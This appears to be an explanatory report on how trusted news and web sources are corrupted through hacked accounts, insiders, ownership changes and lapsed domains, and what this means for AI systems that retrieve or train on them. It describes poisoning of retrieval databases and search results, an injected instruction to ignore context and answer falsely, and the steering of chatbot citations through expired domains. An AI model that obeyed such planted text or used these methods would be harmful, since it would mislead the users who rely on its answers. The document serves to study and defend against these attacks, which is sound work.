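# Compromised news and web sources: how a trusted source is corrupted and how AI systems can detect it

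## What it means for a trusted source to be compromised

Many AI systems answer questions about the news, companies, medicine and law from text that other people publish. A chatbot reads news sites to say who won an election, a trading program reads a wire service, and a research assistant reads Wikipedia and the pages a search engine returns. These systems cannot check the facts firsthand, so they depend on publishers that have been right before and generally treat the next item from such a publisher as probably right.

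A publisher's reputation is a good guide to its content only while the publisher stays the same. Hackers break into newspapers, owners sell respected titles, companies let their web addresses lapse so that a stranger can buy them, and newsrooms lose the staff who used to check their stories. The publisher's name usually survives these changes, so readers and machines keep trusting the content because the publisher was reliable in the past.

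A *source* is a publisher, site, account or data provider whose output a system takes in under one name. A *feed* is the stream of items a system receives from one or more sources, and a news aggregator's feed may carry items from hundreds of sources. A *compromised source* is one that earned trust by being reliable but whose current output no longer deserves it, because of an attack, a change of control or decay. *Source poisoning* means deliberately corrupting a trusted source so that those who rely on it take in false content. A source can be compromised without anyone poisoning it, as may well be true of a medical reference site that nobody has updated for ten years.

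The word "trusted" here has its meaning from computer security, where engineers call a component trusted if the system depends on it, whether or not it deserves that. They call it trustworthy if there is evidence that it will not fail. A compromised source is still trusted in this sense, although it is no longer trustworthy.

"Source poisoning" has no settled definition, and research on it uses several terms that each cover part of the subject. The most common is *data poisoning*. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, uses that term for attacks by someone who controls part of a model's training data, and puts attacks that modify the web pages or documents a model reads while in use under a separate heading, "resource control". INSS (2026), an Israeli security think tank, also applies data poisoning to retrieval-based systems. *PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2024) calls the planting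 of false text in the collection a system searches "knowledge corruption", *Trustworthy RAG* (Giri, Hasan and colleagues, 2026) calls it "knowledge poisoning", and *RevPRAG* (2024) calls it a "retrieval corruption attack". People who work on stolen passwords use the term *account compromise*. *Poisoned Source Code Detection in Code Models* (2025) covers a different subject, malicious samples of program code. Most of these terms leave out the source's reputation, built over years, which source poisoning exploits. A knowledge corruption attack, for example, can succeed from a new website.

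"Poisoning" can also refer to planting instructions for a model in a source. *ContextCite* (2024) describes a news article into which someone has inserted an instruction to ignore everything else and give a false answer about an election. Security researchers call this indirect prompt injection. Zou and colleagues cite earlier studies in which detectors caught injected instructions very reliably, but a false report written in ordinary newspaper prose need not contain any instruction for a detector to find.

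### Four cases that look alike

Some sources that publish false stories under respectable-looking names have not been compromised, because they were never reliable. DFRLab's *Sanctioned Kremlin-affiliated content persists via Pravda Network* (2026) describes how, in early February 2026, more than twenty websites linked to the pro-Kremlin Pravda Network ran a story in several languages claiming, without evidence, that President Volodymyr Zelensky of Ukraine had told the Belgian prime minister that the front was in a catastrophic state. A system that keeps any record of sources' past accuracy can discount such sites on that record alone.

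An impostor relies on a reputation that another source has earned. The Kyiv Independent, an English-language Ukrainian news outlet, reported on videos and posts that carried its logo and claimed that Zelensky had imposed sanctions on Americans including Tucker Carlson and Marjorie Taylor Greene. The impostors didn't need access to the outlet's systems, and readers could have checked for the story on its real website. Other sites imitate a type of publication rather than a particular title. An AFP report in The Standard quotes a researcher at NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, on Russian-backed sites that imitate the tone and layout of local newspapers. These sites are harder to expose because there is no original to compare them with.

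Reliable sources also make honest mistakes. A reporter misreads a table, an editor misses the error, and the outlet publishes a false figure. A source that is right 99% of the time is still wrong in one item out of a hundred, so one more wrong item is no evidence that anything has changed. Honest mistakes tend to be scattered and do not systematically serve somebody's purpose, and the people who made them usually want to correct them.

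The remaining case is a reliable source that someone or something has corrupted. On 7 May 2026 hackers got into the blog section of Ukrainska Pravda, a Ukrainian news outlet unconnected with the Pravda Network. According to the International Press Institute's *Ukrainska Pravda hacked by Russian sources* (2026), they had obtained some columnists' passwords and used them to publish the same propaganda text from several accounts. The site and the accounts were genuine, and the columnists' earlier work was their own, so neither a block list of bad sites nor a check for lookalike addresses would have helped. Compromise can also be partial. Here the hackers had access to the blogs, and the Institute does not mention any false news stories.

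### How web and news content reaches an AI system

A language model first encounters the web in its training data, for which developers gather billions of pages and images, far too many for people to read. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) describes two ways of distributing such a collection. Some maintainers publish only a list of web addresses, from which others download the content later. Others publish a snapshot of the content itself, as Wikipedia regularly does. Developers who use a list trust each address because the maintainer included it, even if the page there has since changed. A snapshot preserves the content as it was when copied, but developers still rely on someone else's earlier judgement that it could be trusted. After training, the model generally keeps no usable record of what it learned from which page, so withdrawing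 a bad source is much harder than deleting a file.

*Retrieval-augmented generation* (RAG) brings in documents at the time of the question. Zou and colleagues set out how it works. The operator builds a database of texts. A program called a retriever turns the question $Q$ and each text $T_i$ into a vector, a list of numbers that roughly represents meaning, and scores how close the two are:

$$S(Q, T_i) = \text{Sim}(f_Q(Q), f_T(T_i))$$

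Here $f_Q$ and $f_T$ are the encoders that produce the vectors. The retriever picks the $k$ texts with the highest scores, and the language model answers the question with those texts in its context.

The score measures only relevance. The operator already trusted the text by letting it into the database. A planted text therefore has to resemble the question closely enough for the retriever to pick it, and it has to lead the model to the false answer. Zou and colleagues planted five such texts per targeted question among 2,681,468 clean ones and got the answer they wanted for 97% of those questions, using models from early 2024. They suggest that a real attacker could add texts by editing Wikipedia, posting fake news, running a malicious site or working inside the company.

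*Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content* (2026) notes that RAG systems often search a fixed collection whose sources the operator knows in advance and to which few people can write. This keeps strangers from adding documents, but it offers less protection when a source the operator chose is corrupted, because the operator has already agreed to let in that source's new items. The usual quality tests may not catch the problem either. Giri and colleagues point out that common evaluation tools measure whether an answer is faithful to the retrieved documents, so a system that accurately repeats a false document scores well.

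Systems that search the live web rely on whatever their search service indexes, rather than on a database that can be guarded. Zhang and Stadie (2026) write in *One Fabrication Is Enough* that commercial news search services index major publishers, but also paid press-release wires, syndicated feeds and outlets of low reputation, through which anyone can publish. They tested forecasting systems, which use language models to predict things like share prices, by adding one fabricated article per question to an archive of real news. The article named no real outlet or journalist. Two leading systems, which Zhang and Stadie rebuilt from published descriptions, found it in 88% and 90% of runs on stock-market questions, while a simple forecaster that searched only once found it in 17%. The more thorough systems were more exposed because they read nearly everything on the subject. The trusted source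 here is the search service, since the systems treat whatever it returns as evidence, even from an unknown publisher.

Under a licensed feed contract, a news agency or data company sends its items directly to the AI developer, whose software loads them as they arrive. Someone vets the supplier when the contract is signed or renewed. After that, routine checks mostly confirm that the connection is from the right supplier and uses the right key. This keeps out unknown publishers, who can get into a search index. But an intruder who gets into the supplier's publishing system can send stories through the same connection as the staff, and the feed may then deliver them to every customer at once.

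On all of these routes except training, the developer can also label the content as coming from a good source. The label itself can change a model's answers. *Authority Bias in Language Models* (Kumar and Chopra, 2026) found that crediting a wrong answer to a "verified source" overturned 45% to 88% of otherwise correct answers in seven of eight models.

### Origin, integrity and truth

People who ask whether a report is "authentic" may be asking whether it came from the source it names, whether anyone has altered it, or whether it is true. These questions are separate, but people easily mistake a good answer to one for an answer to another.

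The question of origin is who issued the item. The evidence is its *provenance*, the record of where it came from, who issued it and what anyone has done to it since. When an intruder controls the source, a genuine origin is a weaker reason to trust the item than it seems. In November 2026, for example, hackers used the Kyiv Independent's publishing system and newsletter service to send out false claims.

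*Integrity* is the property that an item has not changed since a stated moment. The usual test is a cryptographic hash, a short string that a program computes from a file and that changes if even one character of the file changes. NIST recommends that providers of training data publish the hashes, so that whoever downloads the data can compute them again and compare. Carlini and colleagues acknowledge that this test also rejects harmless changes, such as resizing or cropping an image. The test detects only changes made after the provider computed the hash, so a file that already contained a false sentence will still pass.

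Checking an article's origin and integrity doesn't show whether it is true, because that depends on what happened in the world. An honest mistake, an article on a propaganda site, and a post from a hijacked columnist's account all have the right origin and perfect integrity. Of the four cases above, only the impostor reliably fails a test of origin. Accurate content can also fail these checks. An impostor may repost a true story to look convincing, and an editor who corrects a wrong date breaks the article's integrity while making it more accurate.

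### Why a small risk matters most for startling claims

A small chance that a source is compromised should only slightly lower one's confidence in most news reports, but it should greatly lower one's confidence in some. An example with invented numbers shows the difference.

Suppose a careful newspaper reports that a large bank has collapsed overnight. Before the report, the probability of such a collapse was 1 in 10,000. If the bank has collapsed, the paper reports it with probability 0.9. If it has not, the paper reports a collapse by mistake with probability 1 in a million.

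Over 100 million such nights, the bank would collapse on 10,000, and the paper would report 9,000 of those collapses. On the other 99,990,000 nights, it would publish about 100 false reports. So 9,000 of the roughly 9,100 reports would be true, and a reader who sees one can be about 99% sure of it.

Now suppose the paper also has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being compromised on any given night, which comes to about 53 minutes a year under an attacker's control. Suppose too that an attacker in control would publish this claim with probability 0.5, whether or not it is true. Among the 99,990,000 nights without a collapse, the attacker has control on about 10,000 and publishes the claim on about 5,000. There are still about 9,000 true reports, but the number of false ones rises from 100 to 5,100, so the reader's confidence should fall to about 64%.

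In general, let $p$ be the prior probability of the claim, $h$ the chance that the uncompromised source reports it if true, $e$ the chance that it does so if false, $c$ the chance of compromise, and $q$ the chance that an attacker publishes the claim. Then:

$$P(\text{true} \mid \text{report}) = \frac{p\,[(1-c)h + cq]}{p\,[(1-c)h + cq] + (1-p)\,[(1-c)e + cq]}$$

With everything but $p$ held at the same invented values, the effect of compromise depends heavily on how surprising the claim was to begin with:

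| Probability of the claim before the report | After the report, no risk of compromise | After the report, 1 in 10,000 risk of compromise |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | above 99.99% | 99.99% |
| 1 in 100 | 99.99% | 99.4% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 98.9% | 63.8% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 47.4% | 1.7% |

A report has two main explanations. Either the event happened and the newspaper reported it, or an attacker made it up. For an everyday claim, the first is thousands of times more likely, so the attack can be ignored. For the collapsed bank, the first has a probability of about 0.9 in 10,000 and the second about 0.5 in 10,000, and this 9-to-5 ratio gives the 64% probability that the report is true. Better fact-checking would barely raise that figure. Even if the newspaper never made an honest mistake, it would rise only to 64.3%, because nearly all the false reports in this case come from the attacker.

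The result depends on the assumption that an attacker would choose this claim half the time. If the attacker would choose it 1 time in 100, confidence stays at about 98%. The lower figure is surely more realistic for a story picked at random, but attackers choose their stories, and a hijacked account is most useful for news that people would not believe from a stranger. According to the Kyiv Independent, hackers who took over the X account of Petr Fiala, then the Czech prime minister, used it to announce that Russian troops had attacked Czech forces near Kaliningrad, and a government spokesperson had to deny it. A startling claim is therefore less likely to be true in the first place and, quite possibly, more likely to be the one an attacker would publish.

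## Break-ins, insiders and changes of control

The example of the collapsed bank used an invented risk of compromise, 1 in 10,000 on any night. The real risk for a source depends on how often someone gets control of it and how long they keep it. A hacker with a stolen password may have only a few minutes before the staff notice, while a new owner can control the source for decades.

### Stolen logins

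Journalists publish through a content management system (CMS), a program for writing, editing and deleting pages. An intruder with an editor's login can usually do the same, under the outlet's name and at its real web address.

On 31 May 2024 hackers published a false story through the Polish Press Agency (PAP), Poland's state-owned news agency. The dispatch appeared at 2 p.m. and announced that Poland would begin a partial mobilisation on 1 July and send 200,000 citizens to Ukraine. Notes from Poland's *Fake Polish Press Agency reports on sending troops to Ukraine* (2024) reports that the agency quickly withdrew it, but it reappeared at 2.20 p.m. and staff had to withdraw it again. Alliance for Securing Democracy's *Russian hack leads to false news agency story about Polish mobilization* reports that the first version stayed up for eight minutes. The government publicly denied the story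 fifteen minutes after it first appeared.

The attackers probably had access for much longer than the few minutes the false story was visible. Krzysztof Gawkowski, the digital affairs minister, told PAP (2024) that they had prepared the attack over a longer period and had used malware to capture an employee's passwords. He said all the signs pointed to Russia, and prosecutors opened an investigation into people working for foreign intelligence. The second dispatch shows that deleting the first had not shut the attackers out. An AI system that trusted the agency again as soon as the false story disappeared could have accepted the same story twenty minutes later.

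PAP reported that afternoon that its leaders had thanked subscribers for helping to stop the story quickly. An editor at a subscribing newspaper can hold back an implausible dispatch and call the government to check. A program that loads dispatches automatically has no editor to do this, and it may keep its copy after the agency deletes the original unless it also acts on withdrawals.

An intruder can also change a story that is already on the site. In late 2021 hackers got into the administration panel of Detektor Media, a Ukrainian outlet that reports on the media, and rewrote a story from 29 November. According to Bukvy, another Ukrainian news site, the new version made false allegations about Zelensky and the businessman Rinat Akhmetov. It contained misspelt Russian words, and readers noticed the change and told the journalists. Without the spelling mistakes, it might have gone unnoticed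 for longer. Editors watch the top of their site, so they tend to see a new false story quickly, but they have less reason to reread an old one. Retrieval systems pick texts by relevance, so a story's age affects their choice less than it affects a human reader's.

The attack on Ukrinform, Ukraine's state news agency, on 11 November 2026 was much cruder. The hackers replaced its homepage with a crossed-out Ukrainian flag, the word ZELENET and a link to a Telegram channel, and they renamed its X account. According to NV's *Хакеры атаковали сайт «Укринформа» и опубликовали сообщение на главной странице*, the agency noticed suspicious activity during the night and was working with the security services by morning, but the attackers still broke through in the evening. Staff removed the image within minutes, but the site was still down later that evening. The agency's director general, Serhii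 Cherevatyi, said it was about the fourth such attack during his time in the post. Few readers would mistake a page like this for news, and the main harm was probably that they couldn't read the agency's real reporting.

### Newsletters and social media accounts

Most outlets send their newsletters through an outside mailing service and post on social networks. Someone who steals the password to one of these accounts can reach its subscribers or followers without getting into the newsroom's own systems.

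In the best-known case, a false tweet moved the US stock market. At 1:07 p.m. on 23 April 2013, someone with access to the Twitter account of the Associated Press (AP), the US news agency, announced that two explosions at the White House had injured President Barack Obama. Virtually all US markets fell within three minutes, according to Reuters' *Hackers seize AP Twitter feed, send market moving bogus message*. KQED's *How a Phony Tweet Moved the Markets* reports that the main indexes lost about 1%, and cites a Reuters estimate that this briefly took $136.5 billion off the value of the S&P 500. The markets recovered almost as fast, and Memmott (2013) reported for the US broadcaster NPR that by 1:45 p.m. the Dow Jones index was more than 120 points above the previous day's close.

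AP reacted quickly by human standards. ABC News' *AP Twitter Hacked, Sends False Tweet of Explosions at White House* (2013) says that AP staff disclosed the breach within ten minutes and Twitter suspended the account after fifteen. By that point, users had passed the message on about 4,000 times. The tweet may have been up for only four minutes, according to a CNBC figure repeated in ASIS's *Hack of AP Twitter Account* (2013). Prices had already fallen by then. Shane Shook, an investigator at the security company Cylance, told KQED that trading programs read news feeds, give extra weight to word combinations such as "White House" and "bomb", and then trade without human approval. His explanation fits the speed of the fall, but he offered no trading records to support it. Investors who sold near the bottom would still have lost money after the market recovered, so even a very short compromise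 can do lasting harm to anyone whose software acts on news immediately.

The hackers had first sent AP reporters phishing emails, messages that trick people into giving away their passwords. In 2018 a US grand jury indicted two Syrian men whom prosecutors accused of hacking for the Syrian Electronic Army, a group that supported President Bashar al-Assad. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Two Members of Syrian Electronic Army Indicted for Conspiracy*, the men allegedly targeted AP, Reuters, The New York Times and many others, and used stolen passwords to deface websites, redirect web domains, steal email and take over social media accounts. If the allegations are true, stolen passwords gave them access to several kinds of system, so an outlet that has lost control of its social media account should also check its website, domain and email.

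A false email is harder to undo than a false post because the outlet cannot delete it from people's inboxes. In early November 2026 hackers took over the account that Ukrainska Pravda used at its mailing service and emailed some subscribers of its morning newsletter about a terrorist attack in Kyiv that had not happened. Focus's *Українську правду зламали* dates the email to the night before Saturday 7 November, while NV puts it a day earlier. Ukrainska Pravda apologised, asked readers not to follow the link at the end or pass the message on, and promised that the real newsletter would return on Monday. Hackers had sent false emails to the Kyiv Independent's subscribers days earlier.

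Attackers sometimes target several outlets on the same day. Tyshchenko (2024), in *Russian hackers attack Ukrainian media sources*, reports that on 18 February 2024 four outlets, including Ukrainska Pravda, asked the government's computer emergency team for help after hackers posted false information on Ukrainian news sites. That evening someone also took over Ukrainska Pravda's X account. If attackers planted the same story on several sites at once, the agreement between those sites would be much weaker evidence than it appeared.

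### Employees with access

An employee can corrupt a news source without stealing a login. One morning in October 2022, crude and racist headlines appeared on the New York Post's website and Twitter account. One called for the assassination of Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, a Democratic member of Congress, and others attributed violent or racist remarks to Republican politicians. Gizmodo's *New York Post Says Tweet Calling for AOC's Assassination Was the Result* reports that the Post announced at about 9 a.m. that hackers had attacked it. By early afternoon, the Post had concluded that an employee was responsible and had fired that person.

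The paper's first diagnosis was wrong even though it could examine its own systems, and a reader or an AI company has much less evidence. The repair depends on whether the culprit is a hacker or an employee. A new password keeps out a hacker who stole the old one, but an employee will be given the new one until the managers work out who is responsible. An employee may also leave none of the technical signs of a break-in, such as a login from a foreign country at night.

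Bukvy had a similar experience in 2021, about a week before the attack on Detektor Media. By its own account, a disgruntled employee breached its security, and officials in Zelensky's administration then used the resulting story against it on social media. Bukvy was part of the dispute, so its description of the officials' motives calls for some caution. But the episode illustrates how a story can keep circulating among people who find it useful, whatever the outlet later does with the original.

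Both of these employees were easy to notice. An employee who wanted to deceive readers rather than shock them could change one figure in an ordinary business story, in the house style and during working hours. If anyone noticed the change, the editor would probably treat it as an honest mistake.

### Suppliers upstream

Much of what an outlet publishes comes from someone else. Clubic's *L'AFP coupe l'accès à sa plateforme après une cyberattaque* explains that the "avec AFP" credit on many French newspaper articles means the text was taken from Agence France-Presse. AFP produces about 2,300 text stories a day. Anyone who could insert a false story among them would reach readers through dozens of newspapers those readers trust.

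In the early hours of 26 November 2026, hackers attacked AFP Forum, the platform where client newsrooms browse and download AFP's stories, photographs and videos. Cybernews' *Hackers strike AFP taking global news platform offline* reports that AFP found evidence that the attackers had used clients' credentials for FTP, an old and widely used file-transfer method. AFP took the platform offline, asked the affected clients to reset their logins, and said that the attack had not affected its core news production. Clients saw a maintenance notice, and *Cyberattack disrupts global news distribution platform at France's AFP* (Antoniuk, 2026) reported that the platform was still offline the next day. AFP had not said whether the hackers stole any data, according to 444.hu's *Kibertámadás érte a francia AFP hírügynökséget* (2026). Cybernews mentions no altered or invented story, so there is no basis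 for treating the attack as a case of false news.

An earlier attack on AFP, in September 2024, shows why delivery needs protecting as well as the newsroom. AFP's *Nota a los clientes*, which the Argentine newspaper La Nación published, warned that hackers might have the passwords to the clients' own servers, where AFP deposits its stories. In principle, someone with such a password could put a false story in the folder where the client's software looks for real ones, and the client would receive it as AFP copy even though nobody had touched AFP's newsroom. AFP did not report that this had happened, and SC Media's *Cyberattack disrupts Agence France-Presse's IT systems* says that the agency's news coverage continued as normal. But even when an agency can vouch for its newsroom, its clients still need to know that the text they receive is the text it wrote.

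Sometimes a supplier publishes the material on a trusted site, so no break-in is needed. Many newspapers rent out part of their website to companies that fill it with press releases and financial news. Mandiant, a security company owned by Google, found a page of this kind in the finance section of the Arizona Republic's website, which a syndication company called FinancialContent supplied. The page credited a press-release service, Times Newswire. A fake news outlet belonging to HaiEnergy, a pro-Beijing influence campaign, then cited the newspaper's web address as its source. The newspaper's journalists may not have seen the text. Such an arrangement can last as long as the contract, and a system that rates whole domains will give the press release the newspaper's rating.

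Attackers can also break in through the publishing software a site gets from a supplier. In May 2026 QiAnXin XLab's *Ghost CMS Mass Compromised via CVE-2026-26980, Now Fueling ClickFix Attacks* described how attackers were exploiting a flaw in Ghost, a program that runs many blogs and news sites. The affected sites included some at Harvard and Oxford. The attackers added malicious code aimed at visitors' computers and, as far as is known, did not plant false stories. Still, a single flaw gave them access to many unrelated, respected sites, and each one stayed vulnerable until its operator installed the update.

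### New owners

A buyer gets the name, archive, web address and accounts legally, and can keep them for as long as the business lasts. No password needs resetting, readers see the same title as before, and the only announcement may be an entry in a company register.

Academic publishing offers the best-documented example. Slashdot's *Invasion of the 'Journal Snatchers'*, a summary of a 2025 report in the journal Nature, describes how recently formed companies with no publishing experience bought 36 legitimate journals for up to hundreds of thousands of euros each. The new owners typically introduced or raised the fees that authors pay to publish. They also published far more papers, often on subjects outside the journal's field. Scopus, a large database that universities use to judge journals, removed all 36. Web of Science, its main competitor, removed 11 of the 17 it had listed.

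These figures are good evidence that the journals changed, but they measure reliability only indirectly. Nobody rechecked a sample of papers from before and after each sale. Elsevier, which owns Scopus, gave the change of ownership itself as a reason for the removals, so they are not fully independent evidence of decline. Its spokesperson told Nature that with new owners there was "no guarantee" that the quality of review had stayed the same. The researchers did find a concrete lapse in many of the journals, which used fake DOIs (the permanent codes that identify papers) or took codes that belonged to unrelated documents. Because the researchers were looking for journals in questionable hands, their list can't be used to estimate how often an ordinary sale leads to worse work.

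Control can also change for political reasons. Poland's new government took over the state-owned media, including PAP, soon after it came to power in December 2023. It then put the agency into liquidation, which is why a liquidator signed PAP's statement about the false mobilisation story. Notes from Poland reports that after the hack, opposition leader Jarosław Kaczyński argued that the takeover had demolished the state's information institutions. The hack is weak evidence for his claim, since malware can capture an employee's password under any management. A new owner or editor is a reason to measure a source's accuracy again, though it may not have changed.

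### Gradual decline

A source can also become unreliable without a hacker or a new owner. A newspaper may dismiss the copy editors who caught its mistakes, or a website may start publishing unchecked text from a language model. Academic publishers sometimes relax their standards after a database accepts a journal, which is one reason Scopus re-evaluates the titles it lists.

This process can last for years and has no clear beginning. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an outlet publishes 600 stories a month and that the share with a serious error rises steadily from 1% to 4% over three years. The number of stories with serious errors rises from 6 to 24 a month, but the average increase from one month to the next is only half a story. A reader who compares this month with last month will see nothing unusual.

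The errors are also honest mistakes, so they resemble those of a good newspaper. Bad prose used to be a useful warning that an outlet was cutting corners, but it is less useful now that a language model can write fluent articles on as many subjects as the owner likes, at almost no cost, even when the figures in them are wrong.

### Why the known cases are mostly crude

The attacks on AP, PAP, Ukrinform and the New York Post were all easy to notice. The first two spread claims that the White House and the Polish government could deny at once, and the other two posted material that hardly anyone would believe. The attackers seem to have wanted attention, or at least didn't mind losing their access within the day. An attacker who wanted to keep that access would make small changes to believable stories.

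The Ghostwriter campaign comes closest to this among the documented cases. *'Ghostwriter' Influence Campaign* (Foster, Riddell et al., 2020) links a series of operations, dating back to at least March 2017, that spread false stories critical of NATO to audiences in Lithuania, Latvia and Poland. More than three years passed before anyone publicly connected them. According to Threatpost, the researchers believed that the attackers had used stolen CMS logins to replace existing articles on real news sites instead of adding new ones. The researchers based this on information from governments and local media and had not confirmed it themselves. John Hultquist of Mandiant told SC Media that it was unclear how the attackers had made the changes without anyone noticing.

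WIRED's *Hackers Broke Into Real News Sites to Plant Fake Stories* describes Ghostwriter's hackers rushing to promote the planted stories on social media before the outlets took them down. Foster and colleagues found that articles under the names of at least 14 invented journalists and analysts also cited the campaign's fabrications. A false claim could therefore survive after the hacked site removed it. Some of the incidents still attracted almost no attention at the time. Cardiff University (2023) concluded that serious gaps remained in knowledge of the operation's scale and authorship, even after years of investigation by governments and security companies.

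Crude attacks are easier to find because the attacker publicises them. They also tend to involve claims that someone in authority can check within minutes, whereas nobody may ever recheck a slightly altered figure in an old report. Victims also have reasons to keep quiet. In its 2024 notice, AFP asked its clients to help it manage the effects of the attack by saying nothing about it. If a company buys a newspaper and slowly ruins it, there may be no incident to report.

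The resulting bias could be large. Suppose hackers break into 100 news sites, 50 crudely and 50 quietly, and the public hears about 48 of the crude attacks and 2 of the quiet ones. Then 96% of the known cases are crude, although the true share is 50%. Nobody knows the real proportions, because undiscovered cases are missing from the count.

The bias also affects estimates of how long a compromise lasts, and therefore of how likely it is at any given moment. If hackers control a source for 15 minutes once in ten years, the chance that it is compromised at any given moment is about 1 in 350,000, but if they control it for 30 days, the chance rises to about 1 in 122. In the earlier table, a report of something with a prior probability of 1 in 100 was still 99.4% likely to be true when the risk of compromise was 1 in 10,000. At a risk of 1 in 122, with the other invented values unchanged, that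 falls to about 69%. A quiet attacker could therefore make even fairly ordinary news unreliable, and the famous cases are poor evidence of how often that happens, because most of them ended within a day.

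## Expired domains and pages that change after they were checked

A stranger who takes over an outlet's old web address, or *domain name*, can keep it for years. As Carlini and colleagues explain, the domain name system grants short leases that the holder has to keep renewing. If the holder stops paying, the lease runs out and anyone else can lease the name, without stealing a password or negotiating with the previous holder.

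The new holder also inherits what security researchers call *residual trust*. Other websites still link to the domain, search engines may still rank it highly because of those links, and news services may still list it under the old title. Criminals exploited this trust long before AI developers began collecting web pages. Carlini and colleagues cite earlier studies of people who took over the domains of defunct banks, or who used a lapsed domain to receive email meant for its former owner.

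### The Ashland Daily Tidings

The Ashland Daily Tidings began publishing in southern Oregon in 1876. Rosebud Media, its last real owner, bought it in 2017 along with a sister paper, the Mail Tribune. Rosebud closed in January 2023, and the papers' web domains became inactive. The Tidings website came back almost immediately, with a staff page listing eight reporters. InvestigateWest's *AI slop is already invading Oregon's local journalism*, which carries an investigation by the public broadcaster OPB, describes what was behind the revived site.

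None of the eight was a Tidings reporter. The site's outdoors writer, Joe Minihane, had supposedly travelled more than 1,200 miles around Oregon in his first month to write ten stories. The real Minihane is a British author who had been to Oregon once, on holiday in Portland. Two other names belonged to correspondents of the Daily Mail in London, and another to a sports writer at a different Oregon newspaper. Three of the journalists told OPB they did not know that anyone was using their names or pictures. After OPB started contacting people, more than half of the names disappeared from the staff page, and the existing stories under those names appeared with new bylines.

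The stories came from real newsrooms. Bert Etling, a former Tidings editor who now runs Ashland News, noticed articles that closely matched his reporters' work, with new headlines, slightly different wording and the same quotations. Ryan Haas, the editor who led the investigation, told OPB listeners that the site published 250 to 400 articles a month and took material from most of Oregon's main news outlets. He thinks the operators used an "AI spinner", a program that rewords an article to make the copying harder to spot. They probably did it for the advertising money.

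According to the site, a company called Difference Media had acquired it in 2021. Difference Media is a Christian music company in Texas, and an official there said it owned no newspapers and had never heard of the Tidings. The date doesn't fit either, because Rosebud still owned the paper in 2021. Accounts differ on whether the Tidings closed in 2021 or 2023. Haas said Rosebud merged its two papers and later shut everything down, so the earlier date may refer to the merger.

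Nobody managed to stop the site. Rosebud's owner, Steve Saslow, still held the trademark, but his lawyers told him that the operators were abroad, probably in China, and that he could spend $100,000 looking for them without success. Google removed its advertisements from some pages, though the main page still carried them in December 2024. *The case of the zombie newspaper in Southern Oregon* (Chávez and Haas, 2025) reports that new articles were still appearing almost every day in January 2025.

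One man who had moved to Ashland from California told Haas that he had seen Daily Tidings delivery boxes around town and assumed the website was legitimate. Old links and directory entries can mislead an AI system in a similar way.

The formula in the first section gives the effect on a report's value. After the takeover, the chance of compromise $c$ is 1. If the new holder publishes a claim with the same probability $q$ whether or not it is true, then:

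$$P(\text{true} \mid \text{report}) = \frac{pq}{pq + (1-p)q} = p$$

The report does not change the probability of the claim. The Tidings was not quite that bad, since its operators mostly copied real journalism and many of the articles were probably roughly accurate. A system that judged the site only by its errors might therefore have found little wrong with it until its operators had a reason to publish something false.

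### Other revived titles

The Clayton County Register, an Iowa newspaper founded in 1926, merged with a neighbouring paper in 2020 and took a new name. Someone then filled its old domain with articles about investments. Editor & Publisher's *How a small Iowa newspaper’s website became an AI-generated clickbait factory* describes how Tony Eastin, who invests in his spare time, searched Google for a pharmaceutical company and found a garbled story that the news tab still listed under the newspaper's old name.

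Eastin and a friend, Sandeep Abraham, tried to find out who was responsible. In *How a former Iowa newspaper’s name was hijacked to produce AI-generated clickbait*, Kennedy mentions clues that led to a server in Germany, a Polish website and a Chinese regional propaganda department. One of the investigators replied under the post that they had not accused the Chinese Communist Party of running the site and strongly suspected one person and his company in Poland. They thought the motive was money, but worried that propagandists could use the same method.

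The Unofficial Apple Weblog (TUAW), a technology blog that had been closed for about ten years, was sold. 404 Media's *A Beloved Tech Blog Is Now Publishing AI Articles* reports that it went to a private equity firm and then to a company in Hong Kong, which published new articles under the names of former writers. The company also ran old articles through a summarising program and republished the results, often under the wrong writer's name. Someone who follows an old reference to TUAW may therefore find a different text from the one cited.

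Some operators do this on a large scale. The Online Journalism Awards' *Kate Knibbs covers the Generative AI Media Muck* summarises a WIRED investigation that found one entrepreneur in Serbia running more than 2,000 such sites, including the website of the Hong Kong newspaper Apple Daily and an official Vatican site. An old domain already has visitors, and WNYC Studios' *Meet the Serbian DJ Running an AI Clickbait Business* explains that he had learned how hard it is to attract them to a new site.

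### Lapsed domains in search results and chatbot answers

In November 2025, false stories about British benefits topped the rankings in Google Discover, a feed that automatically recommends articles to phone users. *Google promises Discover ‘fix’ as more fake AI stories top rankings* (Waugh, 2025) reports that one story, which promised free television licences to everyone over 60, was visible to 2.95 million people. It came from a site called "mountainbrooksolarproject". Malcolm Coles, the consultant who spotted the stories, thought that spammers were "probably buying lapsed domains". Jean-Marc Manach, a French journalist with a database of more than 8,300 AI-generated sites in French, said that most spammers buy expired domains that Google News or Discover used to index. The article includes no registration records to confirm that the sites behind the British stories used expired domains.

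Press Gazette's *Google promotes fake content to millions on Discover news platform* reports that the false information also appeared in AI Overviews, the AI-generated answers at the top of Google's search results. Google promised a fix, and PYMNTS's *AI Fake News Found Its Perfect Home in Google Discover* says the company has since introduced one. Google's public statement did not mention changes of ownership. Search Engine Land's *Google Discover fixing fake AI spam problem* notes that Google Search already had measures against expired domains, so the weakness may have been specific to Discover.

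ChatGPT has cited lapsed domains too. In 2025 Digitaloft, a search-marketing agency, asked it to recommend online casinos and bookmakers and looked at the pages it cited. One was on the former domain of NVA, an arts charity that closed in 2018. About 9,100 other domains, including those of the BBC, CNN and Bloomberg, linked to NVA's old domain, which now promoted casinos not covered by GamStop, the British scheme that lets people with a gambling problem block their own access to gambling sites. Other citations led to the former sites of a drug and alcohol charity and a bag retailer. The agency also found casino pages on sites still in use, including a lawyer's, that hackers had apparently broken into.

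Digitaloft concluded that ChatGPT was not filtering out repurposed domains. Its examples support this for gambling in mid-2025, but it chose gambling because spam was especially common there, and it did not report how many answers were affected. Digitaloft also believed that ChatGPT cited the domains because of their old reputations, but another experiment gives some reason to doubt this. PPC Land's *Marketing agency proves AI responses can be manipulated through targeted content* describes how Reboot Online used expired domains with very few links to get ChatGPT and Perplexity, an AI search service, to name its chief executive "the sexiest bald man of 2025". Reputation can hardly have mattered there, but there was also little competition for the title. A domain's old links may matter more on a question that thousands of pages try to answer.

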